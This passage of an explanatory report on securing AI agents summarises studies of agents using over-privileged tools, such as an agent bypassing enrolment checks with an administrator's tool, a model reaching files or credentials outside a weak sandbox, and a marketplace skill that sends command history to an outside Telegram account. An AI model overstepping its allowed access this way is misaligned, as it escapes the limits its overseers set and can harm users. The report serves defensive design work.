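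Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error saying that the service was briefly unavailable and the request should be retried. The agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks.

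GPT-5.2 usually chose a stronger tool only after weaker ones had failed. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after one weaker tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. These rates probably overstate how often models would do this in ordinary use, because every weaker tool in the test failed on its first call. They still suggest that giving an agent access to administrator's tools is riskier during an outage.

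General safety training didn't reliably reduce agents' use of unnecessarily strong tools. AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral 8B, another small model, that use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Prompting agents to prefer weaker tools and retry before escalating also reduced it, but became less effective after a tool had failed.

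Yang and colleagues then trained small Qwen models for this. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples, then practised with rewards. A model gained 1 point for finishing with weaker tools alone and lost 1 point for using a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. Over-privileged use by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. A Qwen3-4B model that reasons before it answers had the lowest rate after training, at 18.9%.

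The training tools failed on their first call and worked on the second, much like those in the test, so the models may partly have learned the test's pattern. Even after training, Qwen3-8B chose a stronger tool in more than a quarter of scenarios. A gateway that removed the stronger tools would reduce this to zero without preventing any of the tasks, because the weaker tools were always sufficient. Training is more useful when some tasks need the stronger tool and the policy can't specify in advance which ones.

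### Skills that do more than the task needs

An organisation can choose its tools carefully and still bring in excess access through skills, which are shared packages of instructions and code. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590, almost one in ten, did more than a user's task required. One skill was supposed to track a user's focused work sessions and draw a chart, but it also told the agent to collect network settings and command history and send a report to an outside Telegram account.

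Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to a colleague is fine if the user asked for that, but not if they only wanted to read it. SkillScope therefore maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates requests that the skill should be able to handle, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. It flags an action if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Language models make some of these judgements. On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the others.

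Of the 6,590 skills with the problem, 5,541 had it in their written instructions and 1,498 had it in their code, including 449 that had it in both. A scanner that checked only code would have missed 5,092 of the skills, or 77%.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that a risky action runs only when the user's task calls for it. In the test, this reduced excessive actions across all tasks from 472 to 54, and every legitimate task still succeeded. Some excessive actions remained because the agent overlooked the new restriction among the skill's other instructions. Rewriting a skill only improves the agent's instructions, so the clinic should still have the gateway block any call that the policy doesn't allow.

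### Narrow tools or a shell

Some developers question whether agents should have many narrow tools. A shell, or a tool that runs code, can handle tasks nobody foresaw and adds only one description to the context. The ten popular applications that Zhu and colleagues studied, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, have a total of 933 operations. At about 50 tokens per tool, the rate implied by Uppala's estimate, listing a tool for each operation would take about 47,000 tokens per request. Code can also sort through a large file and return only the few lines the model needs. In November 2025, Anthropic recommended that agents use MCP tools by writing code, and the web company Vercel has described removing most of its own agent's tools.

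Even if a shell saves tokens, its commands are harder to check than calls to a narrow tool. Software can compare the amount passed to a refund tool with a limit, but the text of a shell command may not show what the command will do. The effect of `python report.py`, for example, depends on the contents of the file, which an attacker may have written. Such excess power is common in practice. Of the over-privileged skills that Wu and colleagues found, 55% ran commands, code or other operations beyond the user's task.

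*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which tries to limit a coding agent without taking away its shell. A wrapper around the shell recognises common programs that only read or search files. CapScope also limits what the agent may do during the whole task, and it sets this limit before the agent reads any project files or tool output. An attacker's text in the project therefore arrives too late to raise the limit, but it can still influence what the agent does within it. If the agent passes work to a helper agent, the helper's permissions must stay within the same limit.

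Running code in a sandbox is a reasonable compromise because it limits what any command can affect. The sandbox should contain no credentials and only the data the task needs, and it should reach outside services only through the gateway. A script can then run any calculation, but if it makes a call to book an appointment, the gateway checks that call like any other.

This arrangement needs extra precautions. A script can make thousands of permitted calls in the time a model takes to make one, so the gateway has to limit the number of calls. A script can also reverse or encode a patient's name before putting it into a permitted message, so a filter that looks for the name itself will miss it. The sandbox also has to be strong. In Anthropic's test, which used a deliberately weak sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes used files or credentials from outside it.

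Narrow tools suit work that repeats, follows known steps and could do serious harm. General tools suit work where each step depends on what the agent has just found, provided that it can work on a copy. In the clinic, the division might look like this:

| Task | Suitable tools | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment | Narrow tools to view and book slots | The server fills in the patient's identity |
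| Refund a cancelled visit | One refund tool | The server limits the amount and the number of refunds |
| Find out which days have the most missed appointments | Code in a sandbox | The data has no names, and the sandbox has no internet access |
| Fix a fault on the clinic's website | A shell in a sandbox with a copy of the site's code | A developer reviews the change before it goes live |
| Answer a question about medication | A tool that reads only this patient's record | A clinician checks the answer |

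A task can also move from the sandbox to a typed tool. If the manager asks about missed appointments every month, a developer can turn the agent's working script into a typed tool with the month as its only argument. The agent then no longer needs to write code for that report, and the clinic can remove the agent's access to the sandbox unless another task requires it.
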